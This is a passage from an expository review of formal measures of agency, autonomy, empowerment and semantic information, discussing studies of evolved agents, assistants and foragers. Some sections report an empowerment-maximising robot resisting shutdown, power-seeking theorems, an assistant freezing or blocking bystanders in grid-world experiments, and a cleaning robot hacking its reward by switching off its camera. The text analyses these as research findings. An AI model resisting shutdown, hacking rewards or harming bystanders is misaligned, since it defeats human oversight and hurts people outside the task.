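*G* = ln(var(ε<sub>*E*</sub>) / var(ε<sub>*E*,*S*</sub>)),

where ε<sub>*E*</sub> is the error of a prediction from the environment's past alone and ε<sub>*E*,*S*</sub> is the error when the prediction also uses the system's own past. If the first variance is 4 and the second is 1, *G* is ln 4, about 1.39. If the system's past doesn't help, *G* is zero.

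This is easier to use than *A*<sub>*m*</sub> because it works on ordinary recordings of continuous quantities. Barrett and colleagues show that when all the variables are normally distributed, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding amount of information. By the same algebra, *G* is then twice the information that the system's past adds to the environment's past. In other cases the two measures can disagree completely. The last lamp in the table has an *A*<sub>0</sub> of 1 bit but a *G* of zero, because no linear prediction can use the lamp and the coin in combination.

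Seth tested G-autonomy on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. That agrees with intuition, but a stone in the sun would also score high over a short recording, because its temperature a minute from now depends mostly on its temperature now.

### Ninety-seven evolved agents

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many candidate measures of autonomy on agents whose internal structure she knew completely. The agents were Markov brains (evolved networks of logic gates) with at most four hidden units between their sensors and motors. They had to follow a path where a symbol at each bend showed which way to turn. In the easiest condition, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the other two, the program randomly reassigned the meanings for each trial, so an agent had to learn and remember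 them or find a slower workaround.

Albantakis ran 50 evolution experiments for each condition and took one agent from the end of each. The agents that completed every path numbered 50 in the easiest condition, 31 with two reassigned symbols and 16 with four. These 97 all did the job, so differences between them mostly concern how they did it. Four of the measures show where the results agreed and where they parted:

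| Measure | How she obtained it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A*<sub>4</sub>, using four past sensor readings as the environment | From recorded activity | About 0 bits in the easiest condition and 1 bit in the others, with little variation within a condition |
| Causal version of *A*<sub>4</sub> | By putting the network into every possible state | Also higher in the harder conditions, but with large differences within each |
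| Integrated information, Φ | By putting the network into every possible state | Zero for any network without a loop between hidden units |
| Share of the causes of the agent's movements that lie in its hidden units | By tracing the direct causes of each movement | Large differences within every condition, and no correlation with the other measures of autonomy |

*A*<sub>4</sub> had a correlation of 0.85 with *A*\* and 0.70 with its causal version. Since *A*<sub>4</sub> barely varied within a condition, these correlations must come largely from harder tasks raising all three measures, so *A*<sub>4</sub> mainly measured the task. Albantakis thinks *A*<sub>4</sub>'s one bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant right, and that it might vanish if the calculation used a longer history. She warns that with a long enough history, *A*<sub>*m*</sub> might capture only random noise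 in the agent.

An agent could score high on one measure and low on another. In one agent from the easiest condition, the hidden units were responsible for much of its movement, although Φ was zero and its causal *A*<sub>4</sub> was low. Another agent from the same condition had an intermediate causal *A*<sub>4</sub>, but its hidden units contributed little to its actions. Albantakis groups the measures under three headings: whether a system determines its own states, whether it forms a unit separate from its environment, and whether its actions come from within. A single ranking of the 97 agents by "autonomy" would therefore depend mostly on the choice of heading.

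She prefers the causal measures because she thinks autonomy should depend on a system's mechanisms and not only on its observed behavior. These measures are much harder to calculate because they require knowing how the system responds in every state, including states it never enters.

### The same success with different insides

In an earlier essay, *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) uses a simpler task to argue for looking inside an agent. Animats (artificial animals) with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden units had to catch falling blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 experiments had produced an animat with a perfect score. Six of those 13 animats had networks with loops.

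Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats. In one, signals pass only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden units to the motors. In the other, two hidden units also affect each other. The first has a Φ of zero, and the second contains a small subsystem with a Φ above zero. Φ comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, and roughly measures how much would be lost by cutting a system in two at its weakest point. On this theory, the two hidden units form a whole with its own boundary, while any boundary drawn around part of the forward-only network is arbitrary.

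She concludes that success at a task can't show whether a goal means anything to the system itself. She had programmed the goal of catching small blocks into the scoring rule, and an observer could attribute it to either animat equally well.

That conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't depend on Φ, and the positive half of Albantakis's argument is much weaker. Two logic gates that only copy each other would also be integrated in this sense, but nobody would attribute goals to them. Albantakis grants that even the integrated animat is far from having goals of its own, and that it is still undetermined what more it would need.

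The essay implies that Φ could fail as a warning sign in AI. Albantakis notes that a forward-only network, which has a Φ of zero, could in principle do any task given enough units and time steps. In a harder version of the block task, evolution favoured networks with higher Φ, which she attributes to their needing fewer parts. An engineer with plenty of hardware doesn't need to economise on parts, so a system could become very capable, and dangerous, with a Φ of zero.

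### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what happens to it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it to artificial life in 2005. It is the maximum information an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. For an agent in situation *x*,

Emp(*x*) = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A* ; *O* | *x*),

where *A* is a sequence of actions, *O* is the sensor reading after the last of them, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each sequence. Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity. They use it for the most information that a telephone line can carry with the best choice of signals. Here the actions are the signals, and the world between the agent's motors and its sensors is the line.

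Suppose an agent on a grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and always senses exactly where it is. In two steps it can reach the cells marked x, or end where it started, at the @:

```
open ground        corner

. . x . .          @ x x
. x x x .          x x .
x x @ x x          x . .
. x x x .
. . x . .
```

From open ground, the agent has 25 sequences of two moves but can reach only 13 cells. When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart, which here is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or about 3.70 bits. In the corner it can reach only 6 cells, which gives about 2.58 bits, and beside a wall it can reach 9, which gives about 3.17 bits. If every move went in a random direction whatever the agent chose, it would have no empowerment anywhere.

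The agent gets the full 3.70 bits only if it chooses its moves so that all 13 cells are equally likely. If it picks each of its two moves at random, it returns to its starting point a fifth of the time, and its actions carry only about 3.54 bits. Many recent studies use this second kind of figure, called effective empowerment, which is the information carried by the actions an agent actually takes. The difference can be much larger, since someone who always takes the same road to work has an effective empowerment of zero on that trip, even if every other road is open.

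Empowerment doesn't help identify agents, because calculating it requires specifying the actions and sensors first, and there is no obvious way to do that for a glider. Empowerment is more useful as a goal. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will avoid corners, dead ends and broken wheels without being told that these are bad.

### Giving people more options

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself. A robot can't apply those laws without understanding words like "harm". Salge and Polani would have it keep three quantities high instead: the person's empowerment, the person's influence over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. Injuring someone or blocking a doorway they need lowers the first quantity, because either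 one limits what the person can do.

A switched-off robot can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. A robot designed to maximize only its own empowerment would therefore resist being switched off. In Salge and Polani's scheme, the person's influence over the robot includes the ability to switch it off, and whether the robot resists depends on how the designer balances that influence against the robot's own empowerment.

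Yuqing Du and colleagues applied the idea to assistance in 2020. An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants before it can help, and a wrong guess can make it hinder the person. They instead designed one to increase the person's ability to control the environment, whatever the goal. Exact empowerment is too slow to calculate in real time for continuous movement, so they used a faster substitute. They tested the assistant with people steering a simulated craft.

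Empowerment is also close to what alignment researchers mean by power. If the left path at a fork leads to one final state and the right path leads to nine, and the goal is equally likely to be any of the ten, then going right is best for nine of the ten possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. These theorems concern ideal policies averaged over possible goals, so they don't predict what a particular trained system will do.

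An AI that maximises its own empowerment seeks power by definition. Maximising someone else's empowerment only partly avoids the problem. If an assistant took control of the local electricity supply and put it at its user's disposal, the user would have more options but the neighbours would have fewer, and the assistant's objective would include no penalty for that.

### Harm to bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this directly. They built small grid worlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander whom the assistant was not trying to help. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal that moved elsewhere once they reached it, and boxes could block their way. The assistant could move boxes. Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a run, under two assistants:

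*D*<sub>*B*</sub> = (bystander's total with an assistant that acts at random) − (bystander's total with the trained assistant).

If *D*<sub>*B*</sub> is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. They tried assistants with different abilities and two training objectives, one to maximise the user's empowerment and the other to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the percentage of layouts with disempowerment, out of 100 for each row:

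| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. The 96% is the most striking figure. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Whatever the explanation, greater ability did not always lead to more harm.

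Most of the other percentages are harder to interpret. The definition counts any drop, however small. If the experimenters applied it literally, an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would produce a drop in about half of the layouts, so 43% and 56% would be unremarkable. The results also depend on comparing the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. This counted as a loss because an assistant acting at random sometimes moves such a box by accident. It would not have counted as a loss if the comparison had been with an assistant that did nothing.

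In one clearer case, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them had no information about the bystander's goal. It pushed some boxes towards the goal and then stood on it for the rest of the run, while the bystander repeatedly tried to get there.

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the main experiment, so the layouts can't have been typical. In those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The designer also has to decide how much each person counts, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a busy street. The bystanders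 in these tests never adapted to the assistant, but real ones might complain or walk around it.

### What a person's empowerment leaves out

Suppose a woman wants to sit and read in a chair in the corner of the grid. An assistant that maximised her empowerment over a horizon of two steps would carry her to the middle, where her empowerment is 1.12 bits higher. A longer horizon removes this incentive if it gives her time to reach every cell from either place, because her empowerment is then the same in both. But the assistant still has no reason to leave her in the chair.

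Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can bring about, regardless of how much she values them. The option to flood her kitchen adds as much as the option to cook in it. If she asks a friend to lock away her cigarettes, she loses an option, and an assistant trying to increase her empowerment might break the lock. A meal that arrives every evening whatever she does adds nothing. Yang and colleagues consider a similar feature an advantage, because they want to detect when people lose influence even though the same outcomes still occur. But to someone too ill to shop, getting the meals may matter more than having influence over whether they arrive.

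Empowerment also doesn't measure whether her choices are her own. In the original sense, it includes doors she doesn't know about, and it doesn't change if the assistant talks her into always using the same door. Effective empowerment would fall in that case, but it would fall just as far if she had decided to do so herself.

A designer could partly fix this by weighting each outcome, giving the chair a high weight and the flooded kitchen a negative one. But to set the weights, the designer would have to know what the person being helped wants, and empowerment was appealing because an assistant could help her without knowing that.

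## Semantic information and the thermodynamics of self-maintenance

Some researchers have tried to use physics to determine what matters to a system without consulting a designer. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, and only some facts about its surroundings affect whether it succeeds.

### Kauffman's autonomous agents

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, as a bacterium does when it swims up a glucose gradient. *Molecular autonomous agents* (Kauffman, 2003) tentatively defined an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

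Energy does work when something channels its release. Petrol burning inside a cylinder pushes a piston, while in an open dish it only warms the air. A work cycle also returns the engine to its starting state so it can push again. Physicists call the energy available for work free energy, and a system with none left is at equilibrium. A cell at equilibrium is dead, so a living cell has to keep taking in free energy, for example from sugar or sunlight.

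According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), Kauffman held that a cell, unlike an engine, whose cylinder is built by someone else, uses some of its work to build its own equivalents of the cylinder, which then make further work possible. This is close to autopoiesis, except that Kauffman considered reproduction essential. For him, the process is complete when the cell divides and makes a rough copy of itself.

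In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman says that all free-living cells meet the definition, apart from some "weird special cases". A petrol engine doesn't meet it because it doesn't reproduce. Neither does a hurricane, which *Emergence Explained* gives as an example of something that perpetuates itself without reproducing. Viruses fail because they get copied but don't consume energy. The mule is harder to classify. Its cells divide and do work, and the animal plainly looks for food on its own behalf, but it is sterile.

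Kauffman judges definitions by whether they are useful, not whether they are true. The reproduction condition seems to make his definition less useful for identifying agents, because an infertile animal can still forage for itself. But a definition that required only the use of energy would count too many things as agents. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a campfire and a bacterium both use a great deal of energy, but differ in how much of the work goes into producing organisation.

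Neither of Kauffman's conditions mentions perception. A bacterium that swam at random and happened to find enough glucose would meet both of them.

### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, set out to measure how much of a system's information about its surroundings helps it stay in existence. They call this part semantic information, and distinguish it from syntactic information, which is all of the correlation between the system and its surroundings, whether or not it helps the system. Ordinary information theory measures only syntactic information.

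They first need a measure of existence, and they base it on entropy, which is the uncertainty about what state a system is in. For a system that is in state *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

*S* = −Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*).

The entropy *S* is 3 bits if the system is equally likely to be in any of eight states, and zero if its state is certain. Living things must stay within a tiny fraction of their possible states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2<sup>46,000,000</sup>. A bacterium whose entropy is close to the maximum is therefore almost certainly dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability *V* as negative entropy, −*S*, which falls as the system drifts into more of its possible states.

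The method then has four steps:

1. Choose the system, its environment, a time scale τ and the probabilities of their joint starting states.
2. Let the system and environment run for τ, and calculate the system's viability.
3. Return to the start and scramble the correlations. Each state of the system and each state of the environment occurs as often as before, but the pairing is now random. Run both again. The drop in viability is the value of the information.
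4. Scramble only some of the correlations, by removing the system's ability to distinguish certain states of the environment. Find the version that leaves viability unchanged while preserving as little mutual information as possible. The amount it preserves is the semantic information.

If φ is a function that merges some of the environment's states, the last step amounts to

semantic information = min<sub>φ</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>0</sub> ; φ(*Y*<sub>0</sub>)), with *V* unchanged,

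where *X*<sub>0</sub> and *Y*<sub>0</sub> are the starting states of the system and environment.

Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year, so information has very little value for a rock. Some birds, however, hide food and remember where. If someone moved each bird to another's forest, many would fail to find the hidden food and die.

### An agent that knows two things

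Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a nearby stone is equally likely to be red or blue. An agent starts out knowing both facts. It goes to where it thinks the food is and survives only if the food is there. This example uses the probability of survival in place of negative entropy, which would give the same answer as long as there are far more ways for the agent to be dead than alive.

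| What the agent still knows after scrambling | Mutual information | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Place and colour | 2 bits | 1 |
| Place only | 1 bit | 1 |
| Colour only | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The agent has 2 bits of mutual information with its environment. It needs at least 1 bit to avoid any loss of viability, as the second row shows, so it has 1 bit of semantic information. The method did not require specifying beforehand that the colour was irrelevant.

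Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a slightly harder case. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, knows which one contains food, and can eat food up to one place away. It has log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it loses nothing by confusing those three. That leaves about 1.37 bits of semantic information.

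They also reversed the agent's behaviour so that it moved away from the food. The information now reduced the agent's viability, so its value was −13.7 bits of viability, compared with 22.1 for the original agent. The amount of semantic information was still 1.37 bits, because scrambling it would still change viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. If this is measured by amount, the reversed agent is as much an agent as the original. They leave open whether the amount or the value would be the better test, but the value seems much closer to what people mean by acting on one's own behalf.

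A bit of information can gain a system far more energy than it takes to acquire. By Landauer's principle, acquiring one bit at room temperature generally takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of work. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Without the bit that specifies which place, the system misses half a million joules on average.

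### A forager with a faulty sensor

In these examples the agent has its information at the start. A foraging animal acquires information as it goes, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this by transfer entropy,

*I*(*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> ; *X*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *X*<sub>*t*</sub>),

which is how much the environment's present state tells us about the system's next state when we already know the system's present state. It is the autonomy measure *A*<sub>0</sub> with the present states of the system and environment exchanged.

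Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed across a square field 100 units wide, burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. The field starts with 1,000 pieces of food, which decay and reappear at random. The forager collects any food within 1 unit and detects food up to 4 units away. When it detects food, it turns towards it and holds its course until it has collected something.

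They measured viability by expected lifetime and scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. At noise level η, the forager's aim is off by a random angle of up to 180η degrees either way, and each detection gives it log<sub>2</sub>(1/η) bits about the direction of the food. They ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

A little noise made almost no difference. On this plateau the runs averaged about 750 time steps, fifteen times as long as a full tank lasts without food, whereas a forager with a useless sensor should last about one tank. Lifetimes began to fall steeply at

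η<sub>*c*</sub> = (1/π) arcsin(*r*/*R*),

where *r* is the distance at which the forager collects food and *R* is the distance at which it detects it. With *r* = 1 and *R* = 4, this is about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. The reason is geometrical. A forager heading for food 4 units away still passes within 1 unit of it if its aim is off by no more than 14.5 degrees. With any larger error, it can miss.

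The threshold did not change when Sowinski and colleagues varied the forager's speed or had it search by wandering at random instead of moving in straight lines. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because the threshold depends only on what the forager does after detecting food, and every version then heads straight for it.

The figure of 3.6 bits also depends on ignoring small losses of viability. The plateau isn't quite level, because a forager with poor aim takes a slightly longer route. By the paper's geometry, food at the edge of the sensor's range takes an average of 3.17 units of travel to collect at the threshold, compared with 3 units for a perfect sensor. If viability had to stay exactly the same, as it does in the 2018 definition, almost no noise would be acceptable, and a perfect sensor's information has no upper limit. Even with the small loss accepted, 3.6 bits is probably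 more than the forager needs. It can tolerate a larger error when food is closer, so a method that scrambled directions to nearby food more heavily could preserve fewer bits.

Later researchers have applied the framework to systems ranging from bacteria to a model planet. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applied it to bacteria that follow chemical gradients. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk by Maurizio Magarini on this research, which found that a bacterium can have its best chance of survival without maximising its mutual information with its surroundings. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) extends the framework to a model planet and its life, and notes that practical use requires simpler stand-ins for both viability and scrambling. Sowinski and colleagues had made the same compromise by tracking only the nearest piece of food, since the full method needs the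 joint probabilities of every state of the forager and the field.

### Low entropy without life

A crystal maintains very low entropy for millions of years, but it doesn't count as an agent because scrambling its correlations with its surroundings wouldn't change its entropy. Using entropy to judge which information is useful can still give the wrong result, though. Suppose an insect follows a scent into tree resin and ends up in amber. A year later, its body has far fewer possible states than the body of an insect that is still flying, so measured by negative entropy, the scent benefited the trapped insect.

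Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system is alive, or even that it is still the same kind of thing. They consider using the probability that the system stays in its viability set instead, but nobody can list the viable states of a bacterium. Another candidate, the system's distance from equilibrium, is undefined for many systems that exchange energy with more than one source.

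Sowinski and colleagues say that viability, unlike a utility function, comes from within the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are more cautious and write that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend this choice by arguing that a viability function applies to any physical system, and that an agent has to survive to achieve almost any goal. That is a good reason to treat survival as the default, but it doesn't make the measure intrinsic in the way the glider's limits are.

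### What the analyst chooses

The other choices also affect the result. A bird's memory of where it hid food has little value over an hour, but may determine whether the bird survives a winter.

The starting probabilities matter even more. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that hurricanes depend little on information, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm Caribbean water will be in much the same condition an hour later. But suppose the study covers several days and patches of both warm and cold sea, with hurricanes starting only over the warm ones. Scrambling then moves some storms over cold water, where they die out, and calm air moved over warm water may not produce new storms in time to replace them. By this calculation, hurricanes have valuable information about where the warm water is.

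Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary, time scale and starting probabilities that maximize semantic information, which could identify agents automatically. This would replace several arbitrary choices with one rule, but they have not yet tested it. For simplicity, they assume that the boundary stays fixed during the run, so the method can't yet follow anything that grows or moves from one set of cells to another, as a glider does. The alternative is to accept that what counts as an agent depends on the description, as Barzegar and colleagues do when they count both an ant and its anthill as agents.

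### Ends other than survival

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If its information about the intruder's location were scrambled, the bee would be more likely to miss and live. That information therefore has negative value for the bee, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert would describe as a system that behaves "pathologically". The same information has positive value for the colony, so choosing the colony as the system gives a sensible answer here. A similar choice doesn't help with a person who risks her life to climb a mountain, or with a chess program. The program is equally intact whether it wins or loses, so information about the board has no bearing on its survival, even though that is the only information it uses.

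Some later work gives up the special role of survival. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) offers a version of semantic information that doesn't prioritize the viability of any one part of the world. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) counts information as semantic if a system needs it either to achieve its goal or to maintain its existence. This is sensible for a medical device, but the device's goal is set by its engineer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert used survival because they wanted a measure of meaning that didn't depend on an external goal.

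### Does a lack of metabolism explain reward hacking?

A chess program doesn't have to work to stay in existence, and some people think this is why AI systems don't really want anything. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues further that we should expect systems without such motivation to hack their rewards, which means scoring well in ways their designers didn't intend. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for detecting no mess, so it switches off its camera.

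Kiefer describes life as maximising entropy under constraints, which sounds like the opposite of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account. The two are compatible, because an organism can keep its own entropy low while raising the entropy of its surroundings. But Kiefer also thinks that living things make use of random variation inside themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a living brain, thought is inseparable from the physics of the tissue, and small random fluctuations affect what the whole animal wants and does.
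2. A digital computer works only because its circuits suppress such fluctuations. Its program therefore governs a simulated agent like a fixed law from outside.
3. Living things can gradually change their own drives, because no level of their control system is completely fixed. A digital agent has no reason to revise its most basic objective.
4. A capable digital agent that learns from reward will therefore raise its encoded reward by whatever means it can find, and has no possible grounds for doing anything else.

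The second premise fairly describes ordinary computers, but the conclusion depends much more on the agent's goal than on its hardware. A system trained by reward doesn't necessarily pursue the reward itself. If it does, the details of the reward determine what it gains by cheating. A robot whose reward depends on its own camera has a reason to switch the camera off. Another robot with the same chip gains nothing by doing this if its reward depends on a person inspecting the room, so the thermodynamics of the chip can't explain the difference.

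Living things also hack their rewards. Kiefer discusses drug addiction and electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, and replies that such behaviour is pathological in people, who can have grounds for stopping. This is a weaker claim because it concerns whether an agent can stop, not whether it will start. People often give up a drug for their health or their children, and a program with several objectives could have similar reasons. Kiefer concedes that more complicated objectives, including homeostatic ones, may be harder to hack, but he still thinks they miss the point because the program would remain fixed from outside.

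Comparing animals with programs can't settle this, since they differ in far more than their hardware. A better test would run the same learning method, with the same reward, on an ordinary chip and on an analogue device whose physical noise affected its choices. If both cheated equally often, the cause would have to be the reward or the training.

Kiefer's argument is more plausible as an account of what it takes to have values at all, which he calls the possibility of "deep" alignment. But this account requires very little of a system. He treats a fire as a minimal form of life, and he accepts that on this account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Agreement about anything specific would have to come from something else, such as a shared culture or a similar history of learning.

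## Agency as an interpretation of a physical system

Kiefer's account, like most of the earlier definitions, treats wanting something as a fact about the system itself. Starting in the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett instead distinguished several stances that an observer can take towards a system. An observer who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer predicts its next move from its circuits. An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and works out what such a player would do.

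Dennett's view, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, is that taking the intentional stance towards a system shows it to have beliefs and desires only if this explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because saying that it believes the room is at 20 degrees explains nothing that the expansion of mercury doesn't already explain.

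People still disagree about whether the stance's success is evidence that a system really is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they really are agents.

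### An entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals

Dennett left his idea informal and assumed that the observer already knows which object to interpret. Biehl worked on how to identify that object in his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018). He took his working definition of an agent, an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals, from the literature, including the 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues. He then tried to define these terms for worlds like the Game of Life, where nothing marks out the agents in advance.

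For Biehl, an entity is a pattern spread over space and time in which every part makes the other parts more probable. However one divides the pattern *x* into parts *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, the quantity

log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) · … · *p*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>))]

has to be positive. Suppose two cells are each on half the time, but always together. The probability that both are on is 1/2, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, so the pattern scores 1 bit. Two independent cells score zero. This also deals with the two gliders a thousand cells apart, because on a random starting board neither makes the other more likely. Soap bubbles pass the test, as Biehl points out, so being an entity isn't enough for agency.

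Under his definition, an entity acts if a different entity could have existed in the same surroundings and done something else at the next step. The surroundings alone therefore don't determine what the entity does. He defined perception by grouping surroundings according to their effect on the entity's future, much as Beer had done for the glider. He tried these ideas on only two systems, each with two variables and three time steps, and some of the entities he found were counterintuitive. The thesis doesn't define what it means to pursue a goal.

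### Beliefs that update consistently

Biehl's later work with Nathaniel Virgo and Simon McGregor went back to Dennett. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) asked when an observer can treat a machine's internal states as beliefs. An interpretation, in their sense, assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for hypotheses about something hidden. It also includes a model of how the hidden thing produces the machine's inputs.

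The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes's theorem requires. Suppose input *s* takes the machine from state *y* to state *y*′. When the hidden thing itself doesn't change, the condition is

ψ(*h* | *y*′) = φ(*s* | *h*) ψ(*h* | *y*) / Σ<sub>*g*</sub> φ(*s* | *g*) ψ(*g* | *y*),

where ψ(*h* | *y*) is the probability that the interpretation assigns to hypothesis *h* when the machine is in state *y*, φ(*s* | *h*) is how probable *h* makes the input *s*, and the sum covers all the hypotheses.

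One of their examples is a machine that counts heads and tails. Its state is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*). Heads adds one to *a* and tails adds one to *b*. If it starts at (1, 1), then three heads and one tail take it to (4, 2). Let *h* be the coin's probability of landing heads, and assign to each state the belief Beta(*a*, *b*), a standard distribution whose density is proportional to

*h*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *h*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>.

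When the coin lands heads, Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior density by *h*. The result is proportional to *h*<sup>*a*</sup>(1 − *h*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, which is Beta(*a* + 1, *b*). This is the belief assigned to the machine's new state, so the interpretation is consistent.

But Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *k*) passes for the same reason, whatever positive number *k* is. The table compares several interpretations of one machine:

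| Belief assigned to (*a*, *b*) | What it amounts to at (1, 1) | Chance of heads next, at (4, 2) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(*a*, *b*) | Every bias is equally likely | 0.67 | Yes |
| Beta(*a* + 10, *b* + 10) | The coin is probably close to fair | 0.54 | Yes |
| The coin is one of two, which land heads 75% or 25% of the time | Either coin is equally likely | 0.70 | Yes |
| The coin is certainly fair | The same | 0.50 | Yes |
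| The coin's probability of heads is certainly *a*/(*a* + *b*) | The coin is certainly fair | 0.67 | No |

The last interpretation fails because evidence can't change a belief held with certainty. Under it, the machine at (4, 2) would be certain that the probability was 2/3, yet one more head would make it certain of 5/7.

The machine therefore doesn't determine its own prior, the belief it starts with. Virgo and colleagues allow that something outside the machine could determine it, for example if the machine's designer intended a particular interpretation or evolution selected for one.

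The "certainly fair" interpretation works for any machine, including a rock, because it never has to change. In a machine with finitely many states, interpretations that do change exist only if some transitions are impossible. If there is any chance, however small, of jumping from each state to every other whatever the input, only trivial interpretations remain. Taken literally, this condition could rule out a real computer whose memory is subject to random errors. The condition suits an idealised description of the machine better than the hardware, at least until someone works out a version for approximate reasoning.

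Consistent beliefs don't have to be true, either. If a mechanism feeds the counter heads and tails in strict alternation, one can still interpret the counter as estimating the bias of a coin.

### Adding goals and actions

The coin counter doesn't act on its beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extended the method to systems that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the solver can't see the state of the world directly. It specifies the hidden states, how actions change them, what the sensors show and how much reward each action earns in each state.

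One can interpret a system as solving such a problem if the beliefs assigned to its internal states update consistently and its output in each state is the best action given the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo call the system together with the problem an agent.

They used a textbook problem from 1978 to show that such systems exist. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it isn't. An observer can treat the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states, and on that interpretation the machine solves the problem perfectly.

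The reward exists only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives it, so the same machine can be interpreted as having different goals. Suppose the coin counter also guesses the next toss, choosing heads if *a* is at least as large as *b* and tails otherwise. The obvious interpretation is that it wants to guess correctly. It could also be interpreted as wanting to guess wrongly and believing that its sensor reports every toss backwards. Many reported heads would then mean that the coin favours tails, which makes heads the best wrong guess. Mathematically, the second problem is the first with the hidden coin's two sides relabelled, so no experiment on the machine's workings could distinguish the two interpretations.

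### Every behaviour is optimal for something

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) asked which goals and beliefs can be attributed to a system without considering its internal states. They imagined a theorist who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist invents an environment for the system to believe in and an event that counts as success. The theorist may attribute that belief and goal to the system if its behaviour makes success as likely as possible to happen at least once in that environment.

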